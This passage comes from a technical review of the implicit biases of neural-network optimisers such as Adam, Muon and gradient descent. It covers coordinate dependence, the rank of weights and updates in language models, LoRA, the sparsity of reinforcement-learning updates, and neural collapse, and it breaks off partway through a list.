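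A one-dimensional example shows that Adam's update depends on the coordinates. Suppose w is the dot product of two two-entry vectors and the loss is ½w². If both vectors start at (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first step of either gradient descent or Adam moves each vector to (0.9, 0), so w falls from 1 to 0.81. Rotating both starting vectors to (0.707, 0.707) leaves the initial w unchanged. Gradient descent still shortens each vector by 10%, so w again falls to 0.81, but Adam subtracts 0.1 from both entries of each vector, and w falls to 0.74.

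Singh gives a general test for update rules that use only the current gradient G. Rotating the factors by Q turns G into GQ, so a rule respects the symmetry if its update is also multiplied by Q. Singh proves that the rules with this property are exactly those whose update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. Rules of this form respect the symmetry because GGᵀ does not change when G becomes GQ.

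Many optimisers take the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but they measure size differently. For these optimisers, we can tell whether the coordinates matter by checking whether the measure changes under rotation. Gradient descent uses the root of the sum of squares and Muon uses the largest singular value, neither of which changes. Adam corresponds roughly to using the largest absolute entry, which does change.

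Singh then ran nine optimisers on matrix sensing. The task was to recover a 40 by 40 matrix of rank three from 462 weighted sums of its entries, twice the number of free parameters in such a matrix. Every run started from tiny random factors, used no weight decay and continued until it fitted the sums almost perfectly. The recovery error is the distance between the recovered and true matrices, divided by the norm of the true matrix.

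| Optimiser | How it rescales the gradient | Respects the symmetry | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Makes all nonzero singular values equal | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Not at all | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | By one number for all weights | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | By matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | Keeps only the sign of each entry | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
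| Signum | Keeps only the sign of each entry | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | By each entry's recent size | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | By row and column averages | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | By each entry's recent size | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups do not overlap, even when individual runs are compared. The table generously uses the step size that gave each optimiser its lowest recovery error. When Singh instead chose the step size that fitted the data fastest, Muon's error rose to 0.91 and the other eight optimisers stayed in their groups.

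The separation is also less clear for larger matrices. At sizes from 64 to 256, Shampoo did worse than Adam in four out of five cases, although Singh did not tune one of Shampoo's settings. Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank over a longer period. Another symmetric rule designed by Singh had an error of 0.61 on the original task. So respecting the symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank solution.

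The bias also depends on how fast an optimiser grows small singular values compared with large ones. Gradient descent grows the large ones first, while Muon grows them all at the same rate. Muon works very well if the target has exactly rank three, but gradient descent recovered the target better once more than about 4% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values) lay outside the top three directions.

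### How much of Adam's difference comes from the axes?

To isolate the cause, Singh blended Adam with scalar-Adam, which differs only in using one shared scale for all weights. As the blend moved from Adam to scalar-Adam, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.201, and the effective rank fell from 14.5 to 5.4.

A second variant gave each row of a factor its own scale. Rotating the factors mixes entries within a row but leaves the row's sum of squares unchanged, so this variant respects the symmetry while still treating rows differently. It closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, with an error of 0.461. Most of the gap therefore comes from the unequal scales themselves. They give weak directions larger steps, which disturbs the order in which gradient descent would learn them. They also make Adam faster than scalar-Adam, which needed about eight times as many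 steps.

Smaller steps do not remove the difference between Adam's solutions and gradient descent's. Singh used both methods to fill in missing entries of four satellite and aerial images, each with many colour bands. Even with very small steps, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's stayed about 500 to 6,000 times the distance between the solutions of two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. Neither method consistently predicted the missing entries better. With the best step size for each, Adam's error was 11% lower in one setting, and gradient descent's was about 8% lower in another.

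### Twins in an attention head

Attention heads have the same symmetry. A head computes how strongly one word should draw on another from the product of its query and key matrices. Rotating both matrices in the same way leaves these strengths unchanged, as long as the model does not normalise queries and keys separately.

Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had rotated query and key matrices. For comparison, other pairs differed only by a random change to the weights, about the size of a rounding error.

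After the first step with Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the comparison pair. By the end of training, the twins' query-key products differed by an average of 56% of their size. Rotation alone cannot explain this difference, because rotating the factors does not change the product. The twins still had almost the same accuracy. With gradient descent or scalar-Adam, the twins stayed as close as the comparison pairs. With Muon, they drifted apart late in training, but so did the comparison pairs, so numerical error is the likely cause.

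Adam also changed the query-key products along more directions than gradient descent did. The average effective rank of the change was 17.1 for Adam and 12.3 for gradient descent.

The choice of coordinates inside an attention head does not affect the functions the model can compute, but under Adam it influences which solution the model learns. If researchers found features aligned with a head's coordinates, the optimiser would be a plausible cause, because the architecture gives those coordinates no special role. The twin experiments compare products and outputs, so they do not show whether such alignment occurs.

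### From few neurons to many

An optimiser can also be designed to favour sparse weights along the usual axes. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained nonlinear networks by mirror descent with different transformations of the weights, called mirror maps. One map applies arcsinh(θ/√λ) to each weight θ. The same function appeared in the analysis of diagonal networks, with 2α² in place of √λ. Using this map amounts to writing every weight in the network as a difference of squares, u² − v².

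They proved that, for ReLU classifiers with an exponential loss, the direction of the weights again approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the norm at a fixed margin. The mirror map determines the norm. The arcsinh map gives the L1 norm, gradient descent gives the L2 norm, and a map based on cubes gives the L3 norm, which penalises large weights more heavily.

In a two-layer network, these norms reduce to different penalties on a neuron's strength, its output weight times the norm of its input weights. The effect is clearest if we split one neuron into four identical copies that together compute the same function:

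| Mirror map | Penalty on the strengths | One neuron of strength 4 | Four copies of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsinh | Sum of square roots | 2 | 4 |
| None (gradient descent) | Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Based on cubes | Sum of 3/2 powers | 8 | 4 |

The arcsinh map discourages splitting neurons, so it favours few neurons, while the map based on cubes favours many. Gradient descent favours neither, as in the previous section. The arcsinh map also measures input weights by their L1 norm, so unlike gradient descent it favours sparse input weights.

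Jacobs and Montúfar tested this by training a network of 100 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a network with three. With the arcsinh map, most of the weight gathered on a few neurons that pointed in the same directions as the original three. Gradient descent gave a more diffuse solution, and the map based on cubes kept all the neurons in use. To get close to the theoretical endpoints, they had to speed up training as the loss fell and continue until it was below 10⁻⁵⁰. With a larger λ, the solution still looked like gradient descent's after ten times as much training. This matches their theory, in which the time needed can grow exponentially.

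They also trained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, for 1,000 epochs. The arcsinh map left more first-layer weights close to zero and let them remove more of the network's weights before accuracy fell. But the last layer's weights had nearly the same distribution whichever map they used. Accuracy was 82.0% with the arcsinh map and 81.3% with gradient descent.

This comes close to the test proposed in the first section, because the architecture and data stay the same while the bias changes. The paper describes its results as a shift from sparse to dense neuron activations, but its plots show weight sizes and the number of neurons in use, not activation sparsity.

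## Do the assumptions of the proofs hold when large models are trained?

Almost every proof so far assumes that many solutions fit the data exactly, that the weights start close to zero, and that training runs to convergence in tiny steps. Most also assume the network is linear or has only one hidden layer. Large language models break all these assumptions to some degree, so it matters which parts of the proven mechanisms can still operate without them.

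### Language models do not fit their training data

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters, pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Its loss at the end of pretraining was still about 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.7), or 18%, for the correct next token. An exact fit would require 100%.

A model of this size probably could not fit so much text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so this one could store about 58 billion bits. A loss of 1.7 leaves about 2.5 bits per token unpredicted, or 17 trillion bits over the whole dataset, which is about 300 times what the model could store.

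The bias therefore cannot be a selection among solutions that fit the training data perfectly. When a model sees its data only once, every batch is new to it, so its training loss also measures how well it predicts new text. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, found that the training and test losses of language models stayed close throughout pretraining, even when model size grew 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold.

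The first result that still holds concerns the order in which a model learns things. In the running example, 2a + b = 2 had a line of solutions. Suppose the data also require a + b = 1.2. Then only (0.8, 0.4) fits, and a diagonal network ends there however small its initial weights are. But if they are very small and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a switches on first and settles at 1.04. The remaining errors are so small that b then grows 40 times more slowly than it did at the start, and it switches on 26 times as late as a. For most of the time before b switches on, the network is sparse, although the only exact solution is not. The optimization threshold in two-layer networks is another case in which training keeps a solution simple without fitting the data.

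Training can also still favour some weights over others that compute the same function, such as rescaled versions of a ReLU neuron. Vardi reports that in fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, gradient flow never changes the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers, so layers that start with small norms keep roughly equal norms. This balance does not produce sparsity, but which weights training reaches matters for interpretability because two networks with the same outputs can have different activations.

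### Gradient noise in a single pass

In diagonal networks, gradient noise brings the solution closer to the L1 minimum. That result concerns which exact solution training reaches, and the benefit of noise seems to disappear in single-pass training. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and a small GPT-2 language model with different batch sizes. When they repeated the data, the noisier small-batch runs eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, the large-batch runs were better after any given number of steps.

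They then switched a small-batch run to large batches partway through. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. The networks' outputs also became similar. Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy training follows roughly the same path as noiseless training, only less efficiently. They do not expect the weights to match, and they did not measure sparsity, so noise could still affect how a network represents what it has learned.

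Weight decay, by contrast, helps even in a single pass over the data. In Xiao's tests with 151 million parameters, it lowered the final loss from 2.980 to 2.952, although there was no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay's pressure toward low-rank products is therefore present in ordinary pretraining, even if the implicit bias is absent.

### When the data repeat

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Developers who run out of new text have to train on the same text repeatedly, and the assumption that many solutions fit the training data exactly may then become realistic again. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on one billion tokens. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 5.4 billion bits. At its best test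 loss, it would leave about 4.3 billion bits of a dataset that size unpredicted, so it might have room to memorise them all.

Batch size then had the effect that Vyas and colleagues saw with repeated data. With batches of 64 sequences, the best validation loss was 2.977, compared with 3.124 for batches of 512. Late in training, the large-batch run fitted the training data better than the small-batch run did, but fitted new text worse. Min attributes this to the regularising effect of gradient noise, but batches of 16 also did worse than batches of 64, because the extra steps led to overfitting.

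Even here, any sparsity that appeared would be hard to attribute to implicit bias. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for its most overparameterised models was 30 times the usual strength, which is a strong explicit penalty. Developers would also normally stop training when the loss on new text is lowest, rather than when the model fits its training data exactly.

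### Lazy and rich training

The second assumption, a small initialization, puts a network in the rich regime, where it learns features. In the lazy regime, the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the output is almost linear in them:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradients ∇f(θ₀) then act as the fixed inputs of a linear model. With squared error, training has the L2 bias of plain linear regression and learns no new features. A proof about sparse solutions in the rich regime would not apply to a network trained this way.

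Large networks might seem likely to be lazy, because a wide layer can change its output a lot through small changes to many weights. In the standard parameterization, the initial weights in a layer with n inputs have a typical size of 1/√n, and one step size η applies to all layers. A step of gradient descent changes each output weight by about η, and n such changes add up, so the output scores move by about ηn. The gradient for a hidden layer first passes through output weights of size 1/√n, so its activations move by only about η√n. If the width grows 16-fold, there are two natural ways to adjust the step size:

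| New step size | Change in output scores per step | Change in hidden activations per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the old one | Same as before | 1/4 of what it was |
| 1/4 of the old one | 4 times what it was | Same as before |

The first option keeps the scores stable, but the network becomes lazy as it gets wider. The second keeps feature learning going, but the scores grow without limit. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the best step sizes in practice are often close to the second option, even though earlier theory predicted that training would break down when the scores grow this way.

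They attribute this to the loss function. With squared error, larger scores cause larger errors and therefore larger gradients, which can make training unstable. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the error signal is the difference between a predicted probability and zero or one, so it never exceeds one. They proved that hidden layers can then keep learning features at any width, and their experiments with GPT models and simpler networks agreed with this result. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) likewise suggests that practical networks learn features because their width is finite and their steps are larger than infinite-width theory allows.

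Some developers avoid the problem with the maximal-update parameterization, or µP, which scales each layer's initial weights and step size so that hidden activations change by a similar amount at any width. For two-layer networks, µP reduces to the scaling in Chizat and Bach's theorem on the variation norm. Depth can also cause laziness. *Don't be lazy* (2025) shows that some ways of scaling up deep transformers leave layers close to their linear approximation, and that the non-lazy method it proposes needs 12–34% less compute than the previous best method.

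Large models are therefore probably in the rich regime, but the proofs require a stronger condition. In a diagonal network, the initial weights may have to be exponentially small before the L1 bias dominates. A transformer initialized at ordinary scale can change its features substantially while its weight matrices retain much of their random initial values.

### Large steps and a fixed budget

The proofs for classification often describe the limit of infinite training time. According to Vardi, a linear classifier's distance from the largest-margin solution generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T after T steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Liu and colleagues pretrained their model for about 420,000 steps. At that rate, halving the remaining distance would require about 180 billion steps. The model's loss was also still falling, so it had not come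 close to the perfect classification at which this slow convergence begins.

Developers usually fix the amount of training in advance. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters and a planned training length of 20 trillion tokens. The step size rose during the first 200 billion tokens (warmup), then stayed constant until the last five trillion, over which it fell to a hundredth of its peak. In diagonal networks, stopping early makes the solution sparser, so a fixed training length does not necessarily weaken the bias. But Berthier's theorem about the average of the path does not cover this schedule. NVIDIA averaged its model's weights over a window of 500 billion tokens, whereas the theorem concerns the average of the *products* of weights over all of training.

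Large steps can add their own bias. On the loss ½hx², a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so x moves away from the minimum if the curvature h is above 2/η. Gradient descent with large steps therefore cannot settle in sharply curved minima. In many networks, the curvature rises to about 2/η during training and then stays near it, which gradient flow cannot reproduce.

Whether large steps favour sparsity depends on the problem. Vardi describes diagonal networks, trained on inputs with a nonzero mean, that reach the L1 solution with large steps and the L2 solution with small ones. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, however, found no direct push toward sparsity from larger steps. Xiao found that the best step size was well below the largest stable one for language models but close to it for an image classifier. A strong preference for flat minima may therefore be less useful in pretraining.

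### Attention, normalisation and residual connections

The general theorem on margins in nonlinear networks requires homogeneity: multiplying all weights by c must multiply the output by some fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Transformers do not, for several reasons:

- A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + Wx. Doubling W doubles only the second part.
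- A normalisation layer cancels any rescaling of the vector it receives, so larger weights just before it do not make the output larger.
- Attention turns scores into shares with the softmax function. Scores of 1 and 0 give shares of 73% and 27%. Doubling the query and key matrices raises the first score to 4, and the shares become 98% and 2%.

Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks was not well understood. Even in homogeneous networks, nonlinearity can remove a bias that linear networks have. He reports that gradient flow with squared error does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least when the dataset is small.

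### Stepwise learning in transformers

Results about the order of learning are easier to extend to transformers than results about the final solution. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that a simplified transformer learns in steps. They made the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention head diagonal and trained only those matrices. The output then depends on the trained weights only through coordinate-by-coordinate products uᵢvᵢ, as in a diagonal linear network, but it can be a nonlinear function of those products.

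This is enough for the earlier argument that coordinates switch on one after another. That argument requires the slopes of the loss to stay nearly constant between switches, and they do, because weights that are still tiny hardly affect the output, even in a nonlinear network.

At most one coordinate becomes active in each stage. Since the rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, the rank of a head's query-key or value-output product rises by at most one. The proof assumes that no two coordinates become active at the same moment and that each stage ends at a stable point. It doesn't cover ReLU, Adam, or losses such as cross-entropy, under which the weights may grow forever. The diagonal matrices are probably the largest departure from real training, because training must also find the directions in which full matrices grow.

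Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these restrictions, training all the weights of image transformers and GPT-2 from ordinary initial values with Adam and cross-entropy loss. The stable rank of the *change* in the query-key and value-output products rose gradually and ended low compared with that of the initial products. In an image transformer, smaller initial weights made both the gradual growth and the low rank more pronounced, as the theory would predict. However, stable rank can be low even when many smaller changes matter.

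*Focus and Dilution* (2026) drops some of the simplifications in earlier work and analyses gradient flow near successive saddles in a model with attention. In the first stage, two weight matrices outside the query-key block quickly approach rank one. The query and key matrices stay tiny because, when the weights are near zero, changing where a head attends has almost no effect on the loss. The bias toward few directions therefore acts on different parts of the model at different times.

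In experiments with one-block transformers, *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) found that all heads first compete to learn from the same few positions in the text, and the model learns from further positions in later stages. "Sparse" here means that a head attends to few positions, which it can do whether few or many neurons or dictionary directions are active. Whether learning is sequential can also depend on the optimiser. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), simplified attention without the softmax learns one head at a time under gradient flow, but not under a simplified version of Muon.

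These results cover small or simplified transformers, and no theorem describes the solution that a full-size language model reaches. Berthier writes that for networks beyond diagonal ones, "we do not know how to describe the implicit regularization", and hopes that studying the path of training will help. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) empirically tracks the singular values and directions of weight matrices while practical networks train.

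## What rank do the weights and updates of large models have?

Anyone with a large model's weights can measure their rank, but explaining the result is harder. A low rank is evidence of implicit bias only if weight decay, structure in the data and the choice of optimiser cannot account for it.

Measured ranks should also be compared with those of an untrained matrix. Weights usually start as independent random numbers, and a large square matrix of these has an effective rank of about 80% of its full rank but a stable rank of only 25%, because its largest singular value is twice the root mean square of all its singular values. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with a stable rank of 256 may therefore be untrained.

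### Attention products and weight decay

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. They varied only the weight decay on the attention layers. They measured the rank of the query-key and value-output products in attention heads as the share of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the nuclear norm. More decay lowered the rank of both products, and at the common strength of 0.1 the rank was already noticeably lower than without decay. They found the same pattern in an image transformer.

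We would expect this from the identity between weight decay on two factors and the nuclear norm of their product. The architecture also limits the rank: in a model of this size, each head typically works in 64 dimensions, so its 768 by 768 products have rank at most 64, however the model is trained.

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the lower rank can harm language models, but the harm in their experiments was small. The table shows perplexity on new text, with standard errors of at most 0.03. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

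| Decay on MLP weights | No decay on attention | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Some weight decay on attention helped, and even the strongest setting did about as well as none. We can't be sure that rank caused these differences, because weight decay also changes the size of each update relative to the weights.

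Kobayashi and colleagues found that in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty on the two factors almost equals the nuclear norm of the product, as their theory predicts for training with weight decay. This is weak evidence, because the penalty and the norm are already close for random matrices of the same shape (128 rows of 4,096 numbers). The near-equality also doesn't show how low the rank is.

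In small nonlinear networks, low-rank weights seem to depend on weight decay. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with one output and input weights V. For a single example, the gradient of the error with respect to V is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If training reaches a point where the error gradient and the decay term μV cancel on every possible batch of a given size, then swapping one example for another leaves the batch's error gradient unchanged, so all examples must have the same gradient G. Therefore V = −G/μ, which has rank one.

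If the batch gradients are small instead of zero, V is only close to a rank-one matrix, and the distance is at most 2B/μ times the size of the gradients, where B is the batch size. With B = 32 and μ = 0.01, that factor is 6,400, so the gradients have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. A language model that sees new text in every batch never comes close to meeting this condition. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments on regression and classification, the low rank appeared only with weight decay.

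### How much rank does a language model need?

Andriianov and colleagues used Adam to train a language model with 257 million parameters, and penalised the nuclear norm of each weight matrix. Compared with training without the penalty, the mean effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on new text rose by only 1.10%. Adam alone had therefore left more than twice the effective rank that the model needed for nearly the same loss. If training already had a strong bias toward low rank, the penalty should have reduced the rank only slightly.

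Ordinary training also does not produce low-rank weights, judged by how much they can be compressed. Storing an m by n matrix as two factors of rank r takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so it saves space for a square matrix only if r is less than half the full rank. Andriianov and colleagues compressed models with 500 million parameters this way, allowing the loss to rise by up to 4%. They could shrink a model trained with ordinary weight decay by a factor of 1.14, and one trained with the nuclear-norm penalty by a factor of 1.89.

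It was also hard to lower the rank after training. Applying the penalty to a trained model with 124 million parameters for 1,000 steps reduced the effective rank by 15.9% but raised the loss by 2.46%.

### What changes with Muon

Andriianov and colleagues also compared optimisers, using ordinary weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1. Muon and SOAP, which both use the matrix structure of the weights, ended with higher effective ranks than the other optimisers, which had similar ranks to one another. The nuclear-norm penalty could lower the rank under Muon too, but the loss then rose steeply. Adam and Lion had a much better trade-off between rank and loss.

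A single step from a zero matrix shows why Muon might behave differently. Suppose the gradient has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. After one step of gradient descent, the weights have singular values in the same proportions and an effective rank of 1.4. Muon makes all three equal, so the effective rank is 3.

In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) observed something similar in a 12-layer language model whose output matrices all started at zero. The effective rank of these matrices built up almost immediately with Muon, but with AdamW it kept rising through the end of training. The value and MLP matrices also had lower effective ranks with AdamW than with Muon.

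Muon reached a loss of 3.280 and AdamW 3.396, but Goyal and Ramkumar do not think the higher rank of Muon's weights explains its lower loss. They tried variants of Muon that equalised only the smaller singular values of each update. The variants' weights still had high rank, but their losses were all higher than Muon's, the best being 3.309. AdamW, by contrast, performed well despite its low rank.

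Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. The query, key, value and MLP weights all had a higher stable rank in the Muon model. Since the two models performed similarly, the task did not require the lower rank that Adam produced.

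Qu and colleagues relate the difference in rank to two theorems about fitting a single example with a linear model. A simplified Adam finds the solution that minimizes the largest entry, while a simplified Muon finds the one that minimizes the largest singular value. However, both solutions have rank one, so the theorems alone do not explain the difference. It may arise because limiting only the largest singular value lets the others grow up to the same size.

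The pattern also appears outside language models. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network to recognise objects from sets of points in space. Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks in most layers, and its accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points higher. They don't claim that one caused the other. They tuned weight decay separately for each optimiser, so part of the difference in rank could come from the decay.

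According to Qu and colleagues, developers have used Muon to train leading models with up to a trillion parameters, including Kimi K2. So good models can have weights of higher rank than Adam would give them. Such models would be a problem for an explanation of interpretable features that relied on low-rank weights.

### Low-rank updates and low-rank adaptation

Balzano and colleagues looked for low-rank updates by plotting the singular values of the change in one late layer's weights for a multilayer perceptron and two larger image classifiers. Only a small share of the singular values grew noticeably during training.

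But all of these networks sorted images into ten classes, which could explain much of the result. In a linear network with ten outputs, the gradient for every layer is a product that includes the matrix of output errors. That matrix has ten rows, so no gradient can have a rank above ten, however wide the layers are. Gradients in nonlinear networks can exceed this limit, but fitting so few classes may not require it. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so results from ten-class problems may not apply to language models.

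The most practical evidence for low-rank updates comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition:

W = W₀ + c · BA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and c is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries to train, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

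LoRA works when the pretrained weights already do most of what the new task requires and the remaining change fits into a few directions. Qu and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With Adam and r = 8, the scores were:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Programming | 35.6% | 27.9% |
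| Commonsense reasoning | 67.5% | 67.4% |

Eight directions per matrix were enough for commonsense reasoning and almost enough for mathematics, but clearly too few for programming, at least with this training set.

LoRA's low-rank restriction can also be an advantage, because it limits the damage to what the model learned in pretraining. Llama 2's developers pretrained it with Adam. Full fine-tuning with Muon reached 57.4% in mathematics, 4.3 points below full fine-tuning with Adam. With LoRA, the two optimisers' scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

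LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough, not that unrestricted training would have made one. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training favours those that score well, a low-rank change can be enough even when unrestricted training makes a high-rank one.

### Reinforcement learning changes few weights but many directions

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, although the loss had no term to encourage sparse updates. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, left only 6–15% unchanged. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting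 model was almost identical to the first.

Yet the updates had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2–99.8% of the maximum across the matrices of each of four models. A matrix can be mostly zeros and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix is 99.98% zeros and has full rank. Changes scattered over a matrix usually give full rank, even if there are few of them. Mukherjee and colleagues measured ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so the *effective* rank of the updates could be far lower.

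Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by up to half that distance before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam would need about 20 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small changes add up, but many of the totals never become large enough to appear in the stored model.

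*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the learning rate is the main factor in how sparse updates are. In its experiments, reinforcement learning becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, and practitioners typically use higher rates for supervised fine-tuning. The difference in sparsity between the two methods is therefore partly due to the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, for every reinforcement learning algorithm it examines.

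In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement with a test suited to bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any change below 0.00001 as no change, which misses some real changes in very small weights. Using the new test, and mostly newer models, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite work in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored at higher precision.

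Rounding could also affect the rank. Whether an update changes a weight's stored value depends on the weight's size, so even a rank-one update can become a scattered, full-rank difference between two stored models.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes tend to fall in the same places. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Rotating the pretrained weights without altering the model's function removed this agreement, so where the changes fall depends on the coordinates of the pretrained matrices.

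The changes also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular values. Reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more. The rank of a model's weights after reinforcement learning therefore comes mostly from earlier training.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman that LoRA with r = 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning. Training may therefore produce full-rank updates even when rank-1 updates would be enough for the task.

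### The rank of hidden states

Hidden states are the activation vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, stacked these vectors for many inputs and calculated effective rank from the squared singular values. They report the following averages over 12 layers:

| Model | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent | Muon |
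|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 11.12 | Not trained | 16.00 |
| Image transformer, 22 million parameters | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |

Effective rank is computed from squared singular values, so a few large ones can hide many smaller ones. GPT-2's hidden states could therefore use many more of their 768 dimensions than an effective rank of 11 or 16 suggests. For example, if one direction holds 90% of the total squared size and 700 others share the remaining 10% equally, the effective rank is only 2.7, even though the network uses 701 directions.

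The features of the Muon-trained models were also more useful for new tasks, so lower rank did not indicate better features here. Both models in the table are small by current standards, and because their architectures differ, comparing them cannot show how effective rank changes as models grow.

### What is left for implicit bias to explain?

Qu and colleagues' LoRA experiments on Llama 2 come closest to separating the effect of the training algorithm from other explanations for low rank. They compared Adam and Muon on the same data, without weight decay. With r = 8, the stable rank of the LoRA matrices A and B cannot exceed 8, and a randomly initialised A starts at about 7.3. During training, the stable ranks were about 3 to 5 under Adam and 6 to 7 under Muon. Weight decay cannot explain Adam's lower values, and the data alone cannot explain the difference between the optimisers, so this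 looks like an implicit bias of the training algorithm.

A bias toward low rank in large models is not necessarily the one in the theorems, which mostly concern gradient descent from small, balanced starting values. LoRA writes each weight update as a product BA and starts A at ordinary size and B at zero, so the two factors are not balanced. How Adam affects rank relative to gradient descent also varies. In Singh's small transformers, Adam changed the query-key products along more directions than gradient descent did, while in Ruan and colleagues' image transformer, training with Adam gave hidden states a lower effective rank.

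The best support for the proven mechanism is still the experiment by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that varied the size of the initial weights, the factor that matters in the theory. Smaller initial weights made the changes to an image transformer's attention products more clearly low-rank. However, the experiment measured updates in a small model, and there is no comparable evidence here that implicit bias gives large language models low-rank weights.

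## What does neural collapse show about learned representations?

When an image classifier trains for long enough, its last layer usually gives all training pictures of a class nearly the same representation and places the classes equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this pattern and named it neural collapse. A collapsed layer uses far fewer directions than it has neurons, so it could look like evidence that the simplicity biases of small models also shape the features of large ones.

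Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three architectures and seven sets of pictures. Training lasted 300 or 350 passes over the data, well beyond the point at which the models classified almost every training picture correctly. In the last-layer representations, which are the activation vectors that the final linear classifier reads, they found four properties:

1. The variation within each class shrinks toward zero.
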